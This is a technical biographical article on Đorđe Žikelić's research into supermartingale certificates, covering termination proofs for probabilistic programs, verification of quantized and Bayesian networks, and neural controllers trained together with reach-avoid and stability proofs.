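# Đorđe Žikelić on learned supermartingale certificates for safe neural control

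## Žikelić's background and his first certificates, for programs and networks (2017–2021)

Đorđe Žikelić, who also publishes as Djordje Zikelic, is a computer scientist at Singapore Management University. He works in formal methods, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets its specification, and specialises in systems that involve chance. With Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner, he developed a way to train a neural network that steers a machine through a random environment, along with a second network that serves as a proof that the first is safe. The proofs rest on supermartingales, a tool from probability theory that Žikelić first used on computer programs that make random choices.

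The usual way to train such a network is reinforcement learning, which searches for the behaviour with the highest average total reward. An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a delivery drone earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1,000 for a crash. Software that crashes it once in 1,000 flights averages 98.9 points, and so beats software that never crashes but takes a slower route worth 95. Some researchers add a separate limit on the expected cost of violations. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, object that a limit met on average makes violations unlikely and still possible. They are no happier with testing by simulation: a simulated run is always finite, and a car that is safe with probability 99.9% is not good enough once millions of them are on the road. (That last objection also bears on much of Žikelić's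 later work, which proves safety with a stated probability below 1.)

In a *stochastic system*, the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance with a known distribution. For the drone, the state is its position and speed, the action is what the rotors do, and the disturbance is the wind. A *controller* (in reinforcement learning, a policy) is the function, here usually a neural network, that picks an action from the current state. A *certificate* is a function that gives every state a number. Its conditions compare the number now with the number one step later, so a computer can check them one step at a time. If they hold at every relevant state, a theorem implies a statement about the whole run, however long. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, such as the money of a gambler who plays only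 fair or losing games.

The earliest publication on Žikelić's curriculum vitae is a 2014 article on the geometry of quadrilaterals and conics. He took his bachelor's and master's degrees in mathematics at Cambridge, both in 2018. He received his doctorate in 2023 from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), where, according to his website, Chatterjee and Petr Novotný supervised him. ISTA gave him its award for outstanding scientific achievement in 2023 and its prize for an outstanding doctoral thesis in 2024. He has been an assistant professor in Singapore since January 2024.

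Two of Žikelić's collaborators, Chatterjee and Novotný, had already worked on algorithms that find termination proofs for random programs. He joined them on the paper that opens this line of work while he was still at Cambridge. Two others, Henzinger and Lechner, had worked on verifying neural networks. In 2020, with Mirco Giacobbe, they showed that a network can pass verification and then lose the verified property when engineers compress it for cheap hardware. Author order is little further help in dividing the credit, because some of the papers list names alphabetically. Lechner and Žikelić share first authorship of the Bayesian network paper as equal contributors.

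### Proving that a random program stops

Žikelić's first certificates were for *probabilistic programs*, ordinary programs that can also draw random numbers. The most basic question about a program is whether it stops. Without randomness, the classical proof is a ranking function: a number that drops at every step and cannot fall below zero. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan carried the idea over to random programs in 2013 with the *ranking supermartingale* (RSM). This is a function V on states that is never negative and that satisfies, at every reachable state outside the target,

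E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state) − ε

for some fixed ε > 0. A single step may raise V. Only the average has to fall.

Suppose a random walk on the whole numbers steps down by 1 with probability 0.6 and up by 1 with probability 0.4, and stops at 0. The function V(x) = x is an RSM for this walk with ε = 0.2, because from any x above 0 the expected next value is 0.6(x − 1) + 0.4(x + 1) = x − 0.2. If the walk starts at 10 and runs for up to n steps, the expected final value of V is 10 minus 0.2 times the expected number of steps taken. Since V is never negative, that expected number is at most 10/0.2 = 50 for every n. The walk's expected length is therefore finite, so it stops with probability 1. In general, the starting value of V divided by ε is an upper bound on the expected number of steps. Here it is the exact average, because the expected value of V falls by exactly 0.2 with each step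 and the walk ends at exactly 0.

The method does not work for a walk with even odds. This walk also reaches 0 with probability 1, but its expected time to get there is infinite, so no RSM exists for it.

Other programs stop only with high probability, and RSMs alone cannot handle these either. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016) give an example in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, presented at the programming-languages conference POPL in January 2017. Their program has two variables, x starting at 30 and y at 20. Each pass through its loop adds a random number between −1/4 and 1 to x, and a random number between −1 and 1/4 to y. On average, x rises by 3/8 and y falls by 3/8 per pass. The program stops when y falls below 0, unless x falls to 0 first, in which case it loops forever. A long enough run of decreases in x can bring it to 0 first, so the program stops with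 probability less than 1, and no RSM can show that it stops with probability 1.

The obstacle is the *invariant*, the description of reachable states over which the RSM has to decrease. An ordinary invariant must hold on every possible run, even one with a probability of one in a billion. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić relaxed this requirement with the *stochastic invariant*, a set of states and a number p such that a run leaves the set with probability at most p. For the two-variable program, the set requires x to be at least 1 whenever the program checks it, and p is 10⁻⁵. A multiple of y plus a constant works as an RSM inside that set, so with probability 1 the program either stops or leaves the set. Since it leaves with probability at most 10⁻⁵, it stops with probability at least 0.99999.

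The goal "reach the target with probability at least 1 − p" splits into a safety claim (the run probably stays inside the set) and a probability-1 claim (a run that stays inside reaches the target). Žikelić (2025), in *Research Statement*, puts this split at the core of his approach to such goals.

For the safety claim, Chatterjee and colleagues used a mirror image of the RSM, the *repulsing supermartingale*. It starts at a negative value, must be at least 0 on the bad states, and falls by at least ε on average everywhere else, so a run can reach a bad state only if the value climbs to 0 despite this average decrease. By Azuma's inequality, which bounds how far a supermartingale with limited step size can stray upwards, the probability of such a climb shrinks exponentially with its length. In one example, a program that starts at x = 10 passes 500 with probability at most 5.06 × 10⁻⁶. Repulsing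 supermartingales can also refute termination. If one for the program's exit starts below 0, the program has a positive chance of running forever.

### What "sound and complete" covers

Repulsing supermartingales need a limit on how far they can change in one step, do not let the user aim for a chosen probability, and do not exist for some stochastic invariants. *Sound and Complete Certificates for Quantitative Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a simpler function f, called a stochastic invariant indicator. This function is never negative, its expected value never rises, and it starts at or below the chosen probability p. The stochastic invariant is the set of states where f is below 1. The probability that f ever reaches 1 is at most p, because otherwise its expected value would have risen above p. Žikelić's later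 work on neural control uses the same inequality in its reach-avoid certificates.

How tight the bound is depends on the choice of f. Suppose the earlier walk has a trap at 100, so that a run that reaches 100 is lost. The function f(x) = x/100 meets the conditions and equals 0.1 at the starting point 10, which proves that the walk reaches 0 with probability at least 0.9. The function (1.5ˣ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰⁰ − 1) also meets them, its expected value stays constant, and at 10 it equals about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Both bounds are valid, but the exponential function gives the true probability of falling into the trap, while the linear one overstates it by about fifteen orders of magnitude.

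The 2022 theorem shows that splitting the problem into safety and probability-1 arrival loses nothing in principle. If a program stops with probability at least 1 − p, it has a stochastic invariant with that p which almost every run either leaves or stops inside. Every stochastic invariant also has an indicator. The algorithm searches for f and the RSM automatically by writing them as polynomials with unknown coefficients, turning their conditions into constraints on the coefficients, and passing the constraints to a solver. It has to look for both at once because a stochastic invariant fixed in advance may have no RSM.

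With quadratic polynomials, Chatterjee and colleagues found certificates for all their benchmarks in under six seconds each. The probabilities they proved can be far from the true ones. In one benchmark, a walk much like the one above starts at 10, moves by a random amount between −2 and 1, and has a trap at 100. They proved that it stops with probability at least 0.88, but the true probability is extremely close to 1. They explain that such gaps arise because the best polynomial of a fixed degree may fit poorly and because the solver tends to fail as p gets smaller.

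The completeness result is also limited. The theorem reduces proving "stops with probability at least 1 − p" to proving "stops with probability 1", and assumes a method for proving the latter. The algorithm uses RSMs for this, and they miss cases like the even-odds walk. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore call the algorithm only relatively complete, meaning that it finds a proof if one of the prescribed polynomial form exists. Later work by other researchers, *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024), counts none of the earlier termination rules as known to be complete, and gives relatively complete ones for programs with discrete random choices. This is compatible with the 2022 theorem, which assumes a method for proving termination with probability 1 and does not provide one.

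### Other work on programs

A programmer looking for bugs wants the opposite proof, that a program can run forever. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal*, reverse every transition of a non-random program and compute a set that contains every state from which the program can reach its exit. If the original program can reach a state outside that set, no run from there stops. Their method is guaranteed to find non-termination of a certain form. They report that their tool, RevTerm, at least matches the leading tools on benchmarks from the 2019 termination competition, and proves more cases than they do when properly configured. Žikelić goes further in the 2025 statement, writing that RevTerm outperforms all the competing tools in both bugs found and running time.

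In *Equivalence and Similarity Refutation for Probabilistic Programs* (2024), Chatterjee, Ehsan Goharshady, Novotný and Žikelić give a method for proving that two probabilistic programs have different output distributions. It searches for a function of the output whose expected value differs between the two. A supermartingale bounds that expectation from above for one program, and a submartingale, whose expected value never falls, bounds it from below for the other. This was the first fully automatic method for the task that handles infinite-state programs and gives formal guarantees. *Refuting Equivalence in Probabilistic Programs with Conditioning* (2025) extends it to programs that condition their runs on observed data.

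Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses statements about behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Žikelić and four co-authors gave sound and complete witnesses for LTL properties of non-random programs with polynomial arithmetic, in a paper that won a distinguished paper award at the Formal Methods symposium in 2024. By Žikelić's account, their method is the first for such programs with a relative completeness guarantee, and it outperformed existing tools in experiments.

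The remaining program papers apply similar templates to other questions. One bounds the difference in running cost between two versions of a program, to catch slowdowns after a code change. Another bounds the expected cost of probabilistic programs, with applications that include blockchain protocols. A third proves that probabilistic programs terminate by using several ranking functions in order of priority. Žikelić regards the lack of such piecewise methods as the main reason automatic tools for probabilistic programs still handle mostly academic examples.

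### From programs to neural networks

Žikelić's first paper on neural networks is about *quantization* and contains no supermartingales. Quantization means running a network in integer arithmetic with few bits, often 8 or fewer, to save memory and energy. Most verification tools assume the network computes with exact real numbers, but a property that holds under that assumption can fail in the rounded network. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) therefore verify the rounded network bit by bit in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*.

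They first proved that verifying the quantized network is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems lie outside NP, whereas verifying the idealised network is NP-complete. The proof relies on a specification language richer than everyday requirements need, so the difficulty of verifying those requirements remains open.

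Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić then sped up the existing approach, which translates the network and the requirement into one large logical formula and gives it to a solver. They compute in advance the range of values each neuron can take, and use these ranges to delete branches of the activation function that can never apply and to give each variable only as many bits as it needs. They also reuse multiplications that share a bit pattern. They tested the method on a network with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit arithmetic that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For each image, they checked whether changing each pixel by up to a given amount could alter the label. At the smallest amount, the new method settled all 99 cases, against 92 for the better of two baselines. At four times that amount, it settled 54 of 97, and the baseline settled one. The median time per image fell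 from 2,798 seconds to 5.

Nearly all of the gain came from deleting dead branches. Without that step, the number of solved cases dropped from 318 to 88, whereas removing either of the other two tricks lowered it by two or three. A four-layer digit classifier is also tiny compared with the networks that recognise objects in photographs, and Henzinger and colleagues say the same of verified networks in general.

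In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) built verification into training, because checking a network afterwards can show that it is fragile but cannot fix it. They use *interval bounds*, passing a range of values for each pixel through the layers instead of a single image, to obtain guaranteed lower and upper limits on every output. If the lower limit for the right label is above the upper limits for all the others, no change within the range can make the network choose another label. Training raises the right label's lower limit relative to the others' upper limits. Quantized networks round their values in flat steps, which give gradient descent no slope to follow, so the method rounds when it computes the outputs and ignores the rounding when it passes errors back. The accompanying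 verifier always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, and it runs entirely on graphics processors, which older solver-based methods could not do. Lechner and colleagues report better certified robustness than earlier methods, but also that low precision makes this kind of training difficult.

### Bayesian networks and the first learned certificate

Unlike a classifier, which gives one output per input and is then done, a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. A guarantee about single outputs therefore does little to establish that the whole system is safe. Žikelić and his co-authors first used a learned certificate to cover this feedback loop in their 2021 paper on Bayesian neural networks.

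A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution in place of each fixed weight, which lets it express uncertainty. When used as a controller, it draws its weights at random and then acts. With the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, any weight value is possible, however improbable, so there is nearly always some chance of an unsafe action. Lechner and colleagues therefore look for the largest distance ε such that every run is safe forever if each weight stays within ε of its mean. The controller then discards any draw in which a weight falls outside that range.

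The certificate is a *safe positive invariant*, a set of states that contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave for any choice of weights in the box. A second, ordinary neural network represents the set as the states where its output is at least 0. A *learner-verifier loop* finds this network. The learner trains a candidate on sample states. The verifier encodes the three conditions as constraints and uses a solver to search for a violation, such as a state inside the set that the system leaves in one step. The learner then trains on any violation found, and the loop ends when the solver proves that none exists. The procedure then enlarges the box and starts again from the last certificate.

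The three test systems were an unstable linear system, a pendulum that the controller must hold upright (with simplified, piecewise linear physics), and a collision-avoidance task. Each had one controller with random weights from the second layer on and one with random weights throughout. The table gives the widest box that the method proved safe, in standard deviations (σ) of the weights. A dash means the method found no certificate.

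| System and random weights | No retraining on counterexamples | Retraining | Retraining, plus labels from simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, later layers | – | 1.5σ | 2σ |
| Linear, all layers | 0.2σ | 0.5σ | 0.5σ |
| Pendulum, later layers | – | 2σ | 2σ |
| Pendulum, all layers | – | 0.2σ | 1.5σ |
| Collision avoidance, later layers | – | – | 2σ |
| Collision avoidance, all layers | – | – | 1.5σ |

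Without counterexamples, the first guess failed in five of six cases. The best variant took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. A box of 2σ keeps about 95% of the distribution of a single Gaussian weight, and one of 0.5σ keeps about 38%, so the safe version of the all-layers linear controller is much less varied than the trained one. Failing to find a proof for a wider box does not mean that the box is unsafe.

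The systems had two or three state variables, and Lechner and colleagues expect any method of this kind to run into scaling limits. The only randomness was in the controller's weights. The linear system, the pendulum and the approaching intruder followed fixed rules, with no wind or sensor noise. An invariant that no run may ever leave suits such systems, but it would usually be impossible to find under disturbances of unlimited size. Lechner and colleagues named stochastic environments as a problem for future work, and Žikelić was already familiar with supermartingales, which can handle them.

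## Training a neural controller together with its proof (2021–2023)

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) applies ranking supermartingales, previously used for programs, to machines in random environments. A physical state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, replaces the program's variables, and reaching a target region replaces exiting the program. Lechner and Žikelić again share first authorship, and the paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2022.

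They wanted to prove *stability*: from every state in a given range, the system reaches the target region with probability 1 and then stays there. The RSM proves the arrival. The staying is an assumption. The definition requires a region that no disturbance can push the system out of, and the method does not check this. (The group returned to the question in later stability work.)

Control theorists usually prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, which falls at every step, much as friction drains a pendulum's energy. Earlier versions for random systems must equal exactly 0 throughout the target region, which is hard to build into a trained network. An RSM has no such condition, and it also limits how long stabilization takes. As with programs, the expected number of steps from a starting state x₀ is at most V(x₀)/ε, so the probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(εt).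 If V starts at 2 and falls by 0.01 a step on average, the system has at most a 10% chance of needing 2,000 steps or more. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a car going too fast, where it isn't enough to prove that the car will slow down eventually.

The paper presents RSMs as a new kind of stability certificate. In a later talk, *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, Žikelić (2025) traces RSMs themselves to both Kushner's 1966 work on control and the 2013 work on programs. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy had already trained neural RSMs with a single hidden layer for a restricted class of programs, as Lechner and colleagues acknowledge. The main technical advance of the 2022 paper was a way to check neural RSMs of any depth on general nonlinear systems.

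The two experiments used a linear system with limited control force and an inverted pendulum, both with random noise added to the state. Each controller had two hidden layers of 128 units and came from ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method only had to find a certificate for it, which it did for both systems. The checking procedure had two settings, and each was faster on one system. The linear system took 559 seconds with the faster setting and 3,007 with the slower one, while the pendulum took 176 and 2,020 seconds. Lechner and colleagues sketched how to train the controller and certificate together, but did not try it in these experiments.

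### One certificate for arrival and safety

An RSM can only prove that arrival is certain, and it ignores what happens on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, removed both limits. The paper, published at AAAI in 2023, introduces the *reach-avoid supermartingale* (RASM), which proves that with probability at least p the system reaches the target before any unsafe state. It is a continuous function V on states that meets four conditions:

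1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The level in the third condition is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. A run can become unsafe only if V rises from at most 1 to that level, even though V falls on average at every step.

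The proof follows V along a run until either the run reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). If the run reaches the target first, the proof sets V to 0 from then on. If V reaches 1/(1 − p) first, the proof holds it there. The resulting sequence is a nonnegative supermartingale, so by a classical theorem it converges with probability 1. It cannot converge without being frozen in one of these ways, because until then it decreases by at least ε per step on average. So with probability 1, either the run reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p).

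The second step bounds the probability of the upper level. For a nonnegative supermartingale with starting value V₀ and any λ > 0,

P(sup V ≥ λ) ≤ E[V₀]/λ,

where sup V is the highest level that V reaches during the run. This is the inequality behind the stochastic invariant indicators for programs. With λ = 1/(1 − p) and V₀ ≤ 1, the right-hand side is at most 1 − p. The remaining runs, with probability at least p, reach the target without passing through an unsafe state.

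Žikelić's earlier work on programs used a stochastic invariant for safety and a separate RSM for arrival. A RASM proves both with one function, and it includes two older certificates as special cases. With no unsafe states and p = 1, the level 1/(1 − p) becomes infinite, the third condition disappears, and rescaling V satisfies the second, which leaves an RSM. With no target and ε = 0, the conditions become those of a *stochastic barrier function*, which Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced in 2004 to bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe set. Here ε must be 0 because a nonnegative function cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever. RASMs cover every case except p = 1 with unsafe states present, because no finite value of V could then mark a state as unsafe.

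The earlier random walk from 10 to 0, with its 0.6 chance of a step down and 0.4 of a step up, shows how a RASM behaves if 20 is now unsafe. Take V(x) = 1.4^(x−10), which equals 1 at the start. Its expected value after one step is

(0.6/1.4 + 0.4 × 1.4) × V(x) ≈ 0.989 × V(x),

so V falls by about 1.1% a step on average. Between 1 and 19 the smallest such fall is about 0.00055, which serves as ε. At the unsafe state, V is 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 28.9, and 1 − 1/28.9 gives a certified probability of 96.5%. The true probability is 98.3%. The certificate is valid but conservative, and another choice of V does better: with 1.49 in place of 1.4, it proves 98.1%. With 1.5, the average no longer falls and the function is not a RASM at all.

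### How the loop trains and checks

No one can write down such a formula for a neural controller in a complicated environment, so Žikelić and colleagues use a second neural network as V and train it together with the controller. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the group's own methods, describes the procedure in the most detail. The procedure builds on learner-verifier loops for systems without randomness, such as the one Chang, Roohi and Gao published in 2019.

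Training two networks that depend on each other is unstable, so the controller gets a head start. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), first trains it with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. The learner then adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, which is a sum of penalties for breaking the RASM conditions:

- the largest amount by which V exceeds 1 at the sampled starting states;
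- the largest amount by which V falls short of 1/(1 − p) at the sampled unsafe states;
- the average amount by which V fails to fall far enough at sampled states outside the target;
- a penalty on networks whose output changes too steeply, because these are harder to check.

The final layer of V outputs only positive numbers, so the first RASM condition holds automatically. The controller learns from the third penalty, since its actions determine the next states. The learner estimates the average of V over those states by sampling some of them at random. This estimate may be wrong, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

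The guarantee comes from the verifier, which must solve two problems. The first is computing the expected next value of V at a single state. The group's Bayesian network paper used a solver for this step, but that doesn't work here because there is no general formula for the average of a neural network over random inputs. Instead, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into small cells, uses interval bounds to find an upper limit on V over each cell, weights each limit by the cell's probability, and adds the results. For example, suppose the disturbance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the next value of V equals the disturbance. The true average is 0.5. Four equal cells have upper limits of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which give a bound of 0.625, and a hundred cells give 0.505. In the 2022 paper, Lechner and colleagues compared such bounds with averages over 1,000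 samples at 100 random pendulum states and found the bounds tight even with a modest number of cells.

The second problem is that there are infinitely many states. The verifier lays a grid over them so that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and requires V to fall at each grid point by a safety margin. The margin comes from *Lipschitz constants*. A Lipschitz constant of a function is a bound on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Write L_f for the constant of the system's dynamics, L_π for the controller's and L_V for the certificate's. Moving from a grid point to a state within τ of it changes the action by at most L_π τ, and so changes state and action together by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then shifts by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V times that. V at the current state may also be lower than at the grid point,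 by up to L_V τ. It is therefore enough that at every relevant grid point

expected next V < V − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

With L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and L_V = 3, K is 12. At τ = 0.01 the margin is 0.12, so V must fall by more than 0.12 on average at every grid point, which is a lot for a function that starts at 1 or below. The walk's certificate falls by only about 0.011 at the start, which would pass only with τ below 0.001.

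For the starting and unsafe states, interval bounds over whole grid cells are enough. If every check succeeds, a theorem guarantees that V is a RASM. If a check fails, the loop repeats with the points that failed as new samples and with a finer grid. Some failures are false alarms, where V does fall but by less than the margin, and a finer grid can eliminate these. The learner may also return a worse candidate than the previous one. If time runs out, the algorithm returns "unknown".

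The theorem applies to the system as modelled. The user has to supply the dynamics, their Lipschitz constant and the distribution of the disturbances, and the states must stay within a bounded range. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that neither the learner nor the verifier is specific to RASMs, and they expect the loop to work for other certificates whose conditions compare values and expected values of Lipschitz continuous functions.

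### Results on three tasks

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three systems with random noise: a linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task in which an agent has to reach the centre of a square without hitting either of two obstacles. The controller and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run was limited to three hours. In the first experiment, they trained the controllers with 100 rounds of PPO, then looked for the highest p the method could certify.

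They had no existing method to compare with. Methods that approximate the system by a finite model handled only a fixed number of steps, because their errors add up over time, and earlier barrier-function methods needed polynomial dynamics. So they built a baseline from their own 2022 method. It finds an RSM without regard to safety, rescales it to be at most 1 at the start, and calculates the probability from the RSM's lowest value on the unsafe states. On the random walk, this baseline could return V(x) = x/10, which is 2 at the unsafe state and so certifies a probability of only 50%.

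The second experiment used controllers trained for only 20 rounds of PPO. It tested the method first with these controllers fixed, then with further training allowed. The table gives the highest probability certified in each case.

| Task | RSM baseline | RASM | Briefly trained controller, held fixed | Briefly trained controller, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | no proof | 96.7% |
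| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | no proof | no proof |
| Collision avoidance | no proof | 90.4% | no proof | 80.9% |

The first two columns of results support the idea behind RASMs, that a certificate trained for arrival and safety together proves much higher probabilities than one trained for arrival alone. The percentages are lower bounds, so the controllers may succeed more often. The bounds also depend on how the search goes. On the linear system, the controller with the shorter initial training had the higher certified probability.

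Žikelić and colleagues describe the second experiment as repairing unsafe controllers, although failing to certify a controller does not show that it is unsafe. Training the controller as well made certification succeed on two of the three tasks, in four and three rounds of the loop. From the failure on the pendulum, they conclude that the method needs a decent controller to start from. They also conclude that reinforcement learning with a reward tailored to the goal is not enough to produce a controller with a guarantee. The evidence for this is weaker, because the controllers that were held fixed had only a fifth of the usual PPO training.

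The tasks were easy in some respects. In the linear task, every starting state lies within 0.05 of the target, while the unsafe states are more than 1 away. The pendulum starts at most 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) from upright, and nearly half of its starting region is already inside the target. A certified failure probability of up to 10% would also be far too high for software in a car or an aircraft.

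### The cost of a finer grid

All the systems in both papers have two state variables, mainly because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 1,000 points per axis has a million points in two dimensions and 10²⁴ in eight. Lechner and colleagues acknowledged this growth in the 2022 paper and suggested using finer grids only where the check requires them.

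Higher probabilities make the problem worse. V has to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe ones, so its Lipschitz constant L_V must be at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/d, where d is the shortest distance between a starting state and an unsafe one, as Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. At d = 1, this minimum is 9 for p = 0.9 and 99 for p = 0.99. The margin τK grows in proportion to L_V, so for a certificate that has this minimum constant and falls by the same amount per step, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 would require a grid 11 times finer, with 121 times as many points in two dimensions. In practice K is larger still, because computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable and the verifier uses a loose upper bound.

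Badings and colleagues eased this second difficulty with a faster verifier that certifies probabilities up to 99.9999%. The growth with dimension has been harder to address. The 2023 survey left higher-dimensional systems to future work, and Žikelić's 2025 talk still lists scalability as work in progress. Other groups work at a similar scale. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a method for continuous-time systems, and its control tasks include a pendulum with two state variables and a tilt-rotor aircraft with three.

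## Longer tasks, richer goals and repair during operation (2023–2026)

A RASM covers one trip from a starting region to a target. Many tasks have several stages, and a single controller trained for all of them may be too hard to verify. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) split a long task into reach-avoid steps and verify each one separately. They call the method CLAPS, for Compositional Learning for Probabilistic Specifications. Abhinav Verma of Pennsylvania State University joined the four earlier collaborators for this paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

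The user writes the task in SpectRL, a language that other researchers designed for reinforcement learning. It can express reach-avoid goals in sequence ("go to A, then to B") and as alternatives ("go to A or to B"). An existing translation turns the task into a graph where each node is a region of states and each edge is a reach-avoid step with its own unsafe states. The graph has no cycles, so the algorithm can work through the nodes in order from start to goal. For each edge, it trains a separate controller and RASM and uses binary search to find the highest probability it can certify.

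Each RASM covers every state in its starting region, so its guarantee holds wherever in that region the previous controller leaves the system. The probabilities along a route can therefore be multiplied, and three steps certified at 90% each give at least 72.9% for the whole task. If several routes lead to a node, the algorithm keeps the one with the highest probability. It never continues from a node whose probability is already below the required total, because further steps cannot raise it.

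### A tighter bound for each step

Multiplication makes long chains expensive: ten steps need about 99% each to reach 90% overall. Žikelić and colleagues therefore looked for a better bound from the same certificate. Let λ be the level that V must reach at every unsafe state. The original theorem proves a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ. The new version replaces the fall by a fixed amount ε with a fall by a fixed proportion,

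E[V(next state)] ≤ γ V(current state), for some γ < 1,

and requires V to stay above some positive number outside the target. The two definitions are equivalent. A RASM that falls by ε a step also satisfies the new condition with γ = (λ − ε)/λ, so the old training and checking procedure still works.

The improvement comes from the time a run needs to become unsafe. If the system moves by at most Δ in one step, V changes by at most L_V Δ, where L_V is its Lipschitz constant. Climbing from 1 to λ therefore takes at least N = ⌊(λ − 1)/(L_V Δ)⌋ steps, and V shrinks by the factor γ on average in each of them. The new bound is

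P(target reached before any unsafe state) ≥ 1 − γᴺ/λ.

Žikelić and colleagues illustrate this with γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1. At λ = 10 the bound rises from 90% to about 92%, and at λ = 100 from 99% to about 99.9%. The 99.9% bound is unattainable in their own test environment, a square three units wide, because with L_V = 5, V can differ by at most 30 between any two points, and λ = 100 requires it to rise by 99. A larger λ forces a larger L_V, so N can never exceed the distance from the starting region to the nearest unsafe state divided by Δ. The new bound is still better than the old one, but the gain is limited for a given γ, even though they write that the extra factor γᴺ decays exponentially as λ increases.

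### The Nine Rooms test

The test environment, Stochastic Nine Rooms, is a three-by-three block of rooms with walls that the agent must not touch. The agent moves up to 0.1 in each direction per step, with random noise, and must travel from one corner room to the opposite one. A single controller trained with PPO for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and the 2023 RASM method could not certify any probability of it completing the trip safely.

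CLAPS treated the centres of the rooms as intermediate targets and allowed up to four hours for each step. It certified nine steps between rooms, with probabilities from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best complete route has three steps, certified at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and the paper reports 33.0% for the whole trip. The most obvious route, through the bottom right room, failed because one of its steps could not be verified. This favours searching for a route automatically over dividing the task by hand.

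A 33% guarantee is better than none, but too low to justify deploying a robot. The true success rate is probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs of the combined controller touched a wall. The paper acknowledges that the bounds may not be tight and that the algorithm may return nothing.

### Staying in a region

Stability requires the system to stay in the target region forever, whereas a SpectRL task ends when the agent reaches the last region. The group's first stability paper found certificates for controllers that were already trained. *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) studied training the controller and the RSM together. The training easily got stuck when it started from a random controller and needed one with some earlier training, which fits the failure on the pendulum in the RASM experiments.

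That work still assumed that the system could not leave the target region once inside. This assumption is awkward when the controller has yet to be trained, because the controller determines whether, for example, a pendulum can leave a given range around upright. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption. Its *stabilizing ranking supermartingale* certifies that, with probability 1, the system eventually enters the region and stays there, though it may leave and return several times before it settles. In his 2025 talk, Žikelić presents this certificate as one of three extensions of the framework, between CLAPS and a much more general certificate from 2025.

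### Requirements on infinite runs

A patrol robot may have to visit a charging point again and again and never enter a forbidden room. This is an *omega-regular specification*, a requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can express. The class includes every requirement expressible in linear temporal logic. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for proving that a system meets any such requirement with at least a stated probability.

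They first translate the requirement into an automaton with a finite number of modes. At each step the automaton reads which facts hold in the current state, such as "at the charging point", and changes mode accordingly. A run meets the requirement if the automaton can pass through certain accepting modes infinitely often. The certificate depends on both the system's state and the automaton's mode, and it consists of two functions:

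- The safety function is a repulsing supermartingale, as in Žikelić's first paper on programs. The bad states are now the modes from which the automaton can no longer reach an accepting one. If the function starts at or below η < 0, falls by at least ε a step on average and always changes by an amount in an interval of length M, the probability that it ever reaches 0 is at most exp(8ηε/M²).
- The liveness function is never negative. It falls by a fixed amount on average in modes that are not accepting, and may rise by a bounded amount on average in accepting ones. As long as the safety function stays below 0, the system must keep returning to an accepting mode, with probability 1.

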